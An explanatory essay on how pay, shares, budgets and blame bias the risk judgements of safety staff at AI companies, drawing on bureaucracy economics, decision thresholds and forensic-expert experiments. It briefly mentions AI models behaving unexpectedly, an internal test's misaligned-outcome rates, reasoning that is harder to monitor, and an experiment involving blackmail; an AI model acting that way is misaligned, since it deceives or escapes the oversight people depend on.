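# Career incentives and the reliability of risk assessments made by safety staff

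## What the problem is and whom it concerns

A risk assessment is a judgement of how large a danger is, or of whether a safeguard against it is good enough. People who make these judgements for a living often gain or lose depending on the answer. For example, the leaders of an AI company might ask its safety team, whose members own shares in the company, whether a new model is too dangerous to release. If the team said yes, the company would need more tests and safeguards, and the team's budget would grow. But that answer would also hold back the product and reduce the value of the team members' shares. Whoever receives the answer has to act on it without knowing whether either incentive influenced it.

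*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that in November 2026 many staff at these two leading AI developers no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some feared executives would put profit first. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

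Five days before that article, Anthropic had listed on the stock market. It sold its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Some of the shareholders do safety work. Chris Olah, a co-founder, leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Forbes estimated his wealth at about $20 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $2 billion. This gives an idea of how much money can depend on a safety finding, though it is not evidence that the money has distorted his judgement.

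The problem concerns anyone who must act on a risk assessment by safety staff or design the unit that produces it, such as a company director, a regulator, a funder or the head of a safety team. Armies, hospitals, engineering firms and banks faced this problem long before AI companies existed, and much of the useful evidence comes from them.

### Two interests that pull apart

An organisation's safety function is the staff, budget and authority it devotes to finding and judging dangers. An assessor is any person or body that states how large a risk is or whether a safeguard is adequate. Two kinds of interest affect the assessor in the opening case.

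**Unit interest** is the money, posts or standing that an assessor's unit gains when others believe a risk is large. It pushes risk estimates up, which makes false alarms (warnings of a danger that doesn't exist) more likely. **Employer interest** is what the organisation, and the staff who benefit when it does well, gain when others believe a risk is small. It pushes estimates down, which makes misses (failures to warn of a real danger) more likely.

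Both are easy to find in the AI industry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI widened their work with outside evaluators after AI systems repeatedly behaved in ways their developers had not expected. Visible danger brought the evaluators more work. This is unit interest, and it would exist even if every evaluator were scrupulous. On the other side, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that an AI company's value depends on the continued spread of a technology whose developers concede that it could do worldwide harm.

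The two interests don't necessarily cancel out, because nothing makes them equally strong and they affect different people. A bigger budget mostly benefits whoever runs the team, while a falling share price hurts every employee who holds shares, including junior testers who will never control a budget. Suppose the evidence supports a 1-in-20 chance that a model will help someone do serious harm. Unit interest alone might lead the team to report 1 in 10, and employer interest alone might lead it to report 1 in 50. A board that receives an estimate of 1 in 20 can't tell whether it is honest or the result of two errors that offset each other. Those errors may no longer offset each other next year if the share price doubles and the budget stays the same.

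### Four sources of distortion

"Conflict of interest" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Lying is the most obvious of the four faults, and the only one that requires dishonesty. The assessor believes one thing and reports another. Assessors are less likely to lie if they expect to be caught and penalised. Lies are easier to discover when working records are preserved, when colleagues who contradict the official version are protected, and when back-checks are done, in which someone else repeats part of the assessment to see whether the first was accurate.

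An assessment can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because someone with a stake in the result chose what to study or report. A team seeking funds can exaggerate a risk by testing only the scenarios most likely to alarm, and a company can hide one by steering outsiders away from its weak spots. The terms OpenAI agreed in November 2026 with four embedded assessors (outsiders who work inside a company for a time, with access to its models, records or staff) show where such a slant could enter. OpenAI says the agreed scope for METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The four may still report accurately on everything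 they examine. Time limits can have a similar effect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, told readers of its OpenAI assessment that it had cut its scope and had received four business days, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary.

The remedy for slant is to take the choice away from whoever has a stake in the result, or to fix it in public before anyone has seen results. Keeping the test questions secret from the developer can also help, because it then can't prepare a model for them, though it may still have a say in which subjects the test covers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites Google DeepMind staff who write of one such arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

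Sincere but biased belief is harder to deal with, since assessors report exactly what they think. Part of the bias is the role effect, a shift in judgement caused by the side or job a person has been given. Experimenters isolate it by keeping the evidence the same. When the data would let two honest people reach different answers, a stake in one answer can sway an assessor unnoticed. Much of the evidence on AI risk is open to interpretation in this way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative about behaviour outside the test. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's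 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Penalties for lying don't prevent this bias, and neither does a pledge of integrity from someone who already means it. Changing what the assessor stands to gain could work, as could having a second assessor with a different stake judge the same evidence.

The fourth source is the selection of who does the job, which happens before the assessment begins. People who already worry about AI are more likely to want to work on AI safety. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects what they had recently written in public. One of them, Mikita Balesni, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Another, Jasmine Wang, had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, along with 1,385 others, who she roughly guessed made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the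 leading developers. People who enter the field worried may be right, and some will have chosen it because they had looked at the evidence.

Turnover can also leave a company with safety staff who are less worried about risk. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how staff who recognise a danger resign or lose their jobs, while those who remain may never see enough of the facts to recognise it. OpenAI says the three employees it dismissed in October broke its rules on sensitive information. They call that a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts, and the public record does not settle which is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, their effect fits the pattern in the essay, because the staff who stayed are on average a little less alarmed than before. Pay reform would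 not change this. Hiring from other fields might help, as might a panel that includes people who came to the question with no settled view, and a record of who left and why.

A board that mistakes one of these faults for another wastes its effort. If it suspects lying and orders a search of the team's records, it will find no evidence of lying if the real problem is that everyone on the team already thought the same when they were hired.

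### Why a motive does not refute a claim

When assessors stand to profit from a particular answer about whether a model can help someone build a weapon, their interest changes how much their judgment counts as evidence, though it doesn't change what the model can do. Simple arithmetic shows the size of this effect.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a safety team raises the alarm over 90 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Half its alarms are right, so an alarm should raise a board's estimate that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%. If the hope of a larger budget leads the team to raise 405 false alarms instead of 90, only 90 of its 495 alarms are right, or about 18%. An alarm is then much weaker evidence, but it should still leave the board more worried than before. If the team raised the alarm over every model, its alarms would carry no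 information, and the board's estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall below it. The same reasoning applies to a reassurance from someone with shares to protect.

It also explains why a statement against interest, a conclusion that could harm the person who states it, deserves extra weight. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* says OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes on one of its internal tests had fallen from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, and that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. The finding about monitoring is the statement against interest. The lower misalignment rate makes the product look good, so someone outside OpenAI should repeat that test, though OpenAI's interest in the result is not a reason to think the true rate is higher.

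Accusations of self-interest can often be turned on the accuser, too. In the same article Max von Thun, a director at the Open Markets Institute, suggests that big American developers may gain commercially from safety rules as cheaper Chinese models catch up, though he grants that many of their views on safety "are very genuinely held". His own institute campaigns against monopoly, so he also has a position to defend, and dismissing everyone with an interest would rule out nearly every speaker.

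A rule that barred everyone with ties to AI companies would make assessors more independent, but those left would also have much less expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and once worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and the companies that build the newest models control access to them, so an assessor learns the subject by working for those companies or by staying on good enough terms to get access. METR has disclosed that its access encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies" and that some of its staff have close personal ties to people who work there.

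### Who assesses risk in and around an AI company

*Safety researchers* study how models come to misbehave and how to prevent it. They often know the most about a particular danger but seldom have the power to stop a release. They still have some leverage because companies fear losing staff who conclude their employer is in the wrong, as Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*.

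*Evaluation teams* test a given model and write up the results, commonly in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. The risk sections of a system card are one form of risk report, which is a developer's written judgement of the dangers posed by a model or by the developer's own practices.

*Executives and committees* make decisions about the risks that are assessed. Ziosi and colleagues separate risk analysis, which estimates the likelihood and severity of a harm, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable. The interests of the people involved can influence either stage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, from December 2023, describes an early version of the decision process at OpenAI. A testing team reported monthly to an internal advisory group, which sent recommendations to the chief executive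 and the board. Executives made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

Formal power of that kind can be weak. A month earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later after pressure from investors and from staff who held valuable shares, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a part in governing the company, but Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* is that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

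*Outside evaluators* include METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, which looks for covert misbehaviour in models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their task as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. A newer body, AVERI, wants to develop this work into something closer to a financial audit. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, which is another example of Bloomfield's point.

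*Government institutes* have the weakest ties to the companies' profits. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, which also served as secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Staff at these institutes hold no shares whose value could depend on their assessments, but each institute has a budget and reputation to protect, so unit interest affects them too.

### The order of the task

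Someone who receives an assessment from any of these people should first identify who gains from a high estimate, who gains from a low one, and which of them influenced the text. In the opening case, the relevant interests include the team's budget request as well as its shareholdings. These interests indicate the direction of the bias but not its size, so the recipient should then judge how large it is likely to be. It may be too small to change the decision.

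An assessment that could change the decision needs testing, either by having someone recheck the work or by getting a second opinion from someone with the opposite stake. Only this step directly checks whether the claim is true. Changing the arrangement that produced the assessment (whom the team reports to, how the company pays it, who picks its questions) comes last, because it takes longest and because the test may show which fault needs fixing. A board with a release decision due on Friday has time to ask another team to rerun the two or three results on which the verdict depends, but not to redesign its safety function.

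## Working out which way the incentives push

The recipient of a risk assessment can work out which way the assessor's incentives push by filling in a table with six rows: pay, promotion, budget, the outside job market, reputation and blame. In each row, the recipient writes what would happen to the assessor after an alarm and after an all-clear. Only the difference between the two entries matters, so a high salary that stays the same whatever the assessor concludes doesn't push the estimate either way.

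Filling in the table before reading the assessment works best, because people easily think of motives for a conclusion they already dislike. Each table should cover one person and one claim. A researcher who warns that advanced AI could one day kill everyone faces different consequences from one who says that next month's model is too dangerous to release.

The example below is for a salaried safety researcher who owns shares in an AI developer and has to judge whether its new model is safe to release. The entries are typical, and a board should correct them using what it knows about its own company.

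| | After an alarm | After an all-clear | Push on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary unchanged; shares may fall if the release slips | Shares may rise with a successful release | Down |
| Promotion | Managers who need the release may see an obstacle | Managers get their release on time | Usually down |
| Budget | A case for more tests, staff and computing power | A weaker case for growth | Up |
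| Outside job market | More appeal to safety nonprofits and government institutes, less to some developers | The reverse | Depends on the likely next employer |
| Reputation | Respect from other safety researchers, irritation from product teams | The reverse | Depends on whose respect the researcher wants |
| Blame | Little for a false alarm, since nobody can easily show that a model the company held back was harmless | Heavy if visible harm follows | Up |

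The incentives differ in size, so counting the rows won't show which way they push overall. Suppose the researcher holds $1 million in shares, a delay would lower the share price by 3%, and the researcher's alarm has a 1-in-10 chance of causing that delay. The expected loss on the shares is $3,000. If the alarm also cuts the chance of a promotion worth $100,000 a year by ten percentage points, the researcher loses another $10,000 in expectation in the first year alone. In this example the manager's goodwill matters more than the shares, so paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would leave the larger incentive in place. For a founder with billions in stock and the power to stop a release, the shares would matter far more.

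Timing also affects the incentives. The release and the annual review come within months, but the researcher may not be blamed for a missed risk until years later, when they work somewhere else.

The same rows apply to other assessors. Staff at a government institute may face heavy public blame for missing a risk, and the direction in which pay pushes an outside evaluator depends mostly on who funds the work.

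### The unit that wants a larger budget

The best-known theory of the budget row comes from the economist William Niskanen, a former analyst at the US Department of Defense. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest budget he can get. He developed the model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He reasoned that salary, power, reputation and patronage all grow with the budget, and that even an official who only wants to do good needs money to do it.

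The bureau in this model has the unusual power to offer its sponsor (a legislature, say, or a company's board) a whole year's work for a single sum, take it or leave it. The sponsor accepts if the work is worth at least that much to it. The bureau's only other limit is that the budget must cover its costs.

Let Q be the bureau's output, for example the number of safety tests it runs in a year. The value of one more test starts at a and falls by b with each test, so the total value, which is also the largest budget the sponsor will accept, is aQ − (b/2)Q². The lowest possible cost is cQ + dQ². Output is efficient where one more test is worth exactly what it costs:

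a − bQ = c + 2dQ, so Q = (a − c)/(b + 2d)

The bureau keeps going until the total value only just covers the total cost:

aQ − (b/2)Q² = cQ + dQ², so Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d)

The bureau produces twice the efficient output. Suppose Q tests are worth 100Q − Q² and cost 60Q (so a = 100, b = 2, c = 60 and d = 0). The efficient number is 20. Those tests are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves the sponsor 400 better off. The bureau runs 40 tests, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400. The last of them costs 60 and is worth about 20. Although the bureau runs too many tests, an auditor looking for waste would find none, because it runs each one as cheaply as possible.

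The result changes if testing is cheap. At a cost of 40 per test, the bureau stops at 50 tests, because further tests would not increase what the sponsor will pay. Its budget is 2,500, but its necessary costs are only 2,000. Niskanen calls the difference "fat" and warns that an analyst who looks for it "should expect no cooperation from the bureau".

A bureau can also try to raise the value its sponsor puts on the work. Niskanen expected bureaus to do this by appealing to public "need" or military "requirement". A safety unit is especially well placed to do this, because the value of another test depends on how dangerous the model is, and the unit supplies the estimate of the danger. Suppose an alarming report raises the starting value in the worked case from 100 to 110. The bureau's output then rises from 40 tests to 50 and its budget from 2,400 to 3,000, so a 10% rise in the starting value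 raises the budget by 25%.

Weimer (2013) recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* that Niskanen was uncomfortable with his own model because, in the most common case, it implied a bureau that did too much but wasted nothing. Drawing on a critique by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, Niskanen revised the model in 1975 so that officials also cared about slack, the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of the work. Civil service rules stop them from pocketing the slack, so they take it as perks or an easier life.

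In the worked case the slack is 40Q − Q², which is largest at 20 tests. A head who cared only about slack would therefore run the efficient number of tests and charge 1,600 for work that costs 1,200. This head would still gain from an alarm that raised the starting value to 110, because the largest possible slack would rise from 400 to 625. If the objection is right, the unit uses the money differently, but its head still has an incentive to overstate the danger.

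Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials want growth so badly. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) sets out his reasoning. Senior officials do most of the work of winning a bigger budget, but most of the benefit goes to the lower ranks. Senior officials prefer a small unit close to power, with interesting policy work and little routine management. They therefore try to hand the routine work to someone else, a strategy Dunleavy called bureau-shaping.

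He also separated a bureau's core budget, which pays for its own operations, from its program budget, which includes money it passes on to others. Officials' salaries and comforts come mostly from the core budget. A team that tests AI models spends most of its money on its own staff and computing, so by this reasoning it has more reason to seek growth than a foundation that gives most of its money away as grants. But the head of the testing team might rather have five advisers and a weekly meeting with the chief executive than fifty testers. Raising an alarm can help the head get that meeting, though the chief executive could cancel it after several unwelcome alarms.

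Other critics challenged the assumption that the sponsor is passive. Conybeare points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only for a bureau that can practise perfect price discrimination, which means charging the sponsor the most it would pay for every unit. Miller and Moe show in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* that a budget-seeking bureau need not produce too much once the legislature bargains too. A board can bargain by asking what 20 tests would cost as well as 40, and what each extra batch would add.

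Niskanen's own remedies included letting bureaus compete and cutting the pay of a bureau's top 5% of staff as its budget rose, for a given amount of output. The pay formula would be risky in a safety function, where output is hard to measure. The unit's leaders could earn more by testing badly, and the board might not notice until a dangerous model was already in use.

Evidence on whether real bureaus behave this way is inconclusive. *The Budget Maximizing Bureaucrat*, a 1991 volume edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, summarises two decades of tests, and Weimer, who cites it, calls the record "mixed". A researcher can't show that a bureau produces too much without knowing what its output is worth, and public services seldom have a price that would show this. Dollery and Hamburger report that tests using the spending of whole governments had not settled the question. They also describe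 a 1977 survey that found public producers less efficient than private ones in most activities, and a 1982 review of the same studies that attributed the difference to competition rather than ownership. If that is right, a safety unit whose work a second team could take over should waste less than one with a monopoly.

Officials' opinions don't fit the simple version of the theory either. Julie Dolan surveyed senior US federal executives about spending on 15 government programs (Government Executive, 2002). The executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid. Fewer than 10% wanted more for Social Security, compared with 47% of the public. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an executive who sees no need for larger pensions may still want more staff in his own office.

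Some people also act against the incentives in their own table. Weimer says Niskanen came to accept that some officials are zealots for what their bureau produces, and that he said he had been a zealot for efficiency himself. When students asked Niskanen how to avoid conflicts between good analysis and a client's wishes, he told them, "Keep your bags packed." A few years later he left his job as chief economist at Ford rather than prepare analyses supporting import quotas on cars. His advice works best for someone who can find another job, which is one reason to include the outside job market in the table.

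### When it pays to warn

Blame affects how sure an assessor needs to be before raising the alarm. Suppose the assessor thinks a model is dangerous with probability p. A warning turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and then costs the assessor F. An all-clear turns out to be a miss with probability p, and then costs M. Warning is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which is when p is above this threshold:

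p* = F/(F + M)

If a miss harms the public nine times as much as a false alarm, F is 1, M is 9 and the threshold is 10%. Staff whose employer blames them 99 times as heavily for a miss as for a false alarm do best for themselves by warning at 1%. For staff who lose as much from a false alarm as from a miss, the threshold is 50%.

If all of them see the same evidence of a 5% risk, only the staff who fear blame for a miss will warn, although the public would be better off without the warning. At 30%, the staff with the 50% threshold will still keep quiet, although the public would want to know. Nobody has lied about the risk, and everyone may agree on its size. A board should therefore ask for a probability rather than a verdict, and apply its own threshold. An assessor can still skew the probability, but the board can compare it with other people's estimates and with what happens later.

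The formula holds only if the assessor loses nothing by raising a correct alarm. This is often untrue for assessors who own shares in the company, because a warning may lower the share price whether or not the danger is real. If the assessor loses T by raising a correct alarm, the threshold becomes F/(F + M − T). When F and M are both 1 and T is 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. If T equals M, it reaches 100%, and the assessor never gains by warning.

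Blame for misses can also be weaker than it appears. If a company releases a dangerous model and nobody misuses it, the all-clear looks correct. If only one miss in ten comes to light, then for staff who face 99-to-1 blame, the expected blame for a miss falls from 99 to 9.9. Their threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, close to the public's.

### What the statement is then worth

A low threshold makes for many false alarms, and Bayes' rule shows how far a board should discount them. Take a board that puts the risk at 10% before it hears from an assessor who warns in 95% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones. After a warning, the risk is

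(0.10 × 0.95)/(0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.095/0.635, or about 15%

After an all-clear, it is

(0.10 × 0.05)/(0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.005/0.365, or about 1.4%

The warning raises the estimated risk by half, and the all-clear cuts it to about a seventh of its original level. An assessor with shares to protect might show the opposite pattern, warning in only 40% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. The same calculation then puts the risk at 47% after a warning and 6.6% after an all-clear.

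Even the weak warning could matter. With public costs of 1 and 9 the threshold for action is 10%, and 15% is above it.

Nobody has tested an assessor on enough dangerous models to know these rates, so a board has to try a range of values. If the assessor in the first example warned in 40% of safe cases, a warning would mean a risk of about 21%, and if they warned in 80%, it would mean about 12%. Both are above 10%, so the board doesn't need to know the exact rate here. When the answer changes within the plausible range, the board needs better evidence about the assessor or the model.

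### The dispute over who gains from warning about AI

People on both sides of the argument over AI risk accuse each other of having something to gain, often without saying who gains or from which claim.

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued that predictions of human-level AI in the near future bring in funding, and that this distorts what people say. In the comments on her essay, one reader thought an equally persuasive essay could have shown a bias toward distant dates. Taylor answered that courts don't refuse to hear one side just because someone could argue the other. The same reader suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating. Another replied that most researchers considered distant dates the respectable view, and that those who had lived through earlier funding collapses feared hype would cause the next one. Some readers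 also objected to Taylor calling sincere but biased reasoning a scam.

Her charge belongs in the budget row for an organisation that needs grants, where the direction of the incentive depends on what the funder already believes. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes the opposite complaint about Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. According to the post, as late as 2020 the funder's position centred on an estimate that human-level AI was about 30 years away, and such beliefs "were in control of funding". If so, applicants there had little to gain from predicting human-level AI within five years. The two complaints could both be right about different funders, and comparing the grants won by people with near and distant predictions would test them.

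Six years after Taylor's essay, one commenter who had expected enthusiasm for AI to crash conceded that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about its practical importance, whatever their incentives were.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, lists several motives for raising alarm about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. Companies that train large models can use fear to win rules that burden their competitors. Entrepreneurs can impress investors by suggesting that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be valuable. Legislators can present themselves as protectors, and some founders hope to sell compliance services if new rules pass.

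These motives apply mostly to companies, founders and politicians. A salaried researcher gets little from them except attention, which Ng also mentions. He describes people who make a mild warning, receive praise for it, make a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent. This means the incentive in the table's reputation row gets stronger with every public statement, and the same can happen to someone who has built a following by dismissing the danger. Ng says, though, that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He declares his own strong support for open source and prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

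His list also suggests why a company can profit from some warnings and lose from others. A general warning about AI makes its product sound powerful and may bring rules that hurt its rivals, but a finding that its own next model is too dangerous to sell costs it revenue. So evidence that a company gains from general warnings is no reason to discount a specific finding that would delay its product.

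The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views of AI. Wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants concerned with AI's threat to humanity. One nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, plans to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on the subject, said his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views.

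Raising alarm improves both pay and reputation for people who depend on an audience. Sacks's charge therefore fits people who publicise risks much better than people who test models, whose pay and promotion incentives usually discourage alarm. Sacks also has incentives of his own, having recently launched a super PAC (a political spending fund) devoted to AI.

A more specific version of the charge concerns a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Half of respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the survey is biased because AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to AI risk. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that she had written one of the best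 pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

The budget row does point toward alarm here, but the better objections to the AI Impacts survey would hold even if the group had no funders with opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part partly because some questions asked respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. Only 2,778 of roughly 20,000 invited researchers answered, about 14%, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. A repeat survey could give half its respondents different wording and measure how much that changes the answers.

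The opposite charge is that people who warn about AI have too much invested in the companies that build it. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Critics within the field add that many safety researchers have worked for AI companies and stand to profit from their growth. They also say that many enjoy machine learning research, which a pause in development might end. These interests belong in the pay and outside job market rows, and they push the estimate down for any finding that would delay a model.

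Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told the newspaper that AI safety advocates' warnings are not meant to help the developers. But he sees a real risk that many advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose remedies that would hurt them. On his account, the stake affects what people recommend more than how large they say the danger is.

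A safety team can face different incentives when it estimates risk than when it recommends whether to release a model. For example, a team might put the long-run chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and also recommend releasing every model on schedule. The high estimate supports the team's budget and its standing among other safety researchers, while the recommendation protects the value of its members' shares and their relations with management. Both may be right, but the company's board should have someone outside the team check the recommendation separately from the estimate.

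## Estimating how far a role shifts judgement

The table of incentives shows which way an assessor's judgement is likely to shift, but not how far. Records of real assessments can't establish the size of the shift on their own. If a company's safety staff rate a risk lower than outside critics do, their jobs may be the reason, but the two groups may also have seen different evidence or disagreed before they took their jobs. Experiments avoid both problems by giving everyone the same evidence and assigning sides at random. None of the experiments below tested AI safety staff, so a board has to extrapolate from results for psychologists, auditors, law students and members of the public.

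### Forensic experts who scored the same offenders

American courts often rely on psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous a sex offender is, and the prosecution or the defence often picks and pays the expert. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether this affects the experts' assessments in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 such experts to review the same offenders' files and misled them about which side had hired them.

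Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The experts took a free course in two scoring instruments and came back three weeks later to work on what they thought was a large legal case. A retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He gave each group a 15-minute talk and left. The files came from real cases, with the names removed. Only four of the experts saw through the story.

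One of the instruments, the PCL-R, measures psychopathy and relies heavily on the scorer's judgement, for example about whether an offender is "superficially charming". The other, the Static-99R, mostly adds up facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. Prosecution experts gave higher scores than defence experts on both, but the gap was wider on the PCL-R. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports the gaps as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, d can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert does, which would be 50% if role had no effect.

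| | PCL-R (loosely scored) | Static-99R (tightly scored) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size d | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher | 65 to 73% | 54 to 62% |
| Opposing pairs with the prosecution expert far higher | 29% (by more than six points) | 18 to 20% (by more than two standard errors) |

According to Short, none of the Static-99R differences was statistically significant. The blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports a significant difference in one of four cases. Either way, the evidence for a role effect is much weaker on the Static-99R, which is tightly scored.

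The average gap between prosecution and defence experts' PCL-R scores was about three points on a scale that runs to 40. The usual cut-off for being considered dangerous is 30, according to Pacific Standard. If a man averages 30.5 from prosecution experts and 27.5 from defence experts, which side of the cut-off he falls on may depend on who hired the expert. Ordinary scoring error would put the prosecution expert's score more than six points higher in fewer than 3% of pairs, but the researchers found this in 29%.

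An assessor can slant the report that accompanies a score even when the scoring rules are tight. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators about how they report results from the Static-99R, which is tightly scored. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that convey the lowest possible risk. The evaluators had chosen whom they worked for, so the survey can't separate the effect of their role from that of their prior views. Still, an AI company that fixes the scoring rule for a test of dangerous abilities should also fix which comparisons appear next to the score.

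The experts in the 2013 experiment were poor judges of their own bias. After the researchers sent them their results, public-sector experts thought private practitioners would be the ones vulnerable to bias, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced colleagues. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot". A safety team's sincere assurance that its shares don't affect its findings is therefore weak evidence.

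Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Each received a letter and a phone call from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then read the same summary of an ambiguous child abuse case. On a scale of 0 to 100, credibility ratings averaged about 20 among those working for the defence, 27 among those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 among those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060).

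The side did influence which facts the participants named as most compelling (p = 0.047). Those working for the defence picked more of the evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. German experts have to rule out every other explanation before they call a statement credible, and Otzipka and Volbert suggest that this caution may have kept the ratings low in all three groups. If so, a strict default, such as treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, might stop an assessor's role from changing the verdict, but the role could still affect which evidence the assessor picks.

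The researchers had planned for 206 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings. They also cite two earlier experiments. Sauerland and colleagues found a role effect when they gave mock experts letters from opposing sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues found none using the same letters. The role effect is real, but a board shouldn't assume that every assessor who has a side will show it.

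### How little it takes to create a side

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether a role shifts the judgement of law students, whose training in arguing both sides of a question might be expected to protect them. In groups of three, 391 students at two leading American law schools acted out a Supreme Court hearing of an insider trading case. One student in each group was randomly assigned to argue for the government, one to argue for the defendant and one to play a judge. Most classes had 15 to 30 minutes to read the materials and 10 minutes to argue. Spamann then asked each student who would win.

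Of those who had argued for the government, 50% predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. This gap of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of 11 points. Among the judges, 40% predicted that the government would win.

The same gap would appear if 70% of the students gave the answer they would have given in any role and the other 30% followed their side, so it doesn't mean that every student moved by 30 points. We also can't tell which side was biased, or whether both were, because nobody knows the true chance that the government would have won. For the same reason, a board that gets a risk estimate of 2% from one team and 10% from another can't assume that the truth is halfway between them.

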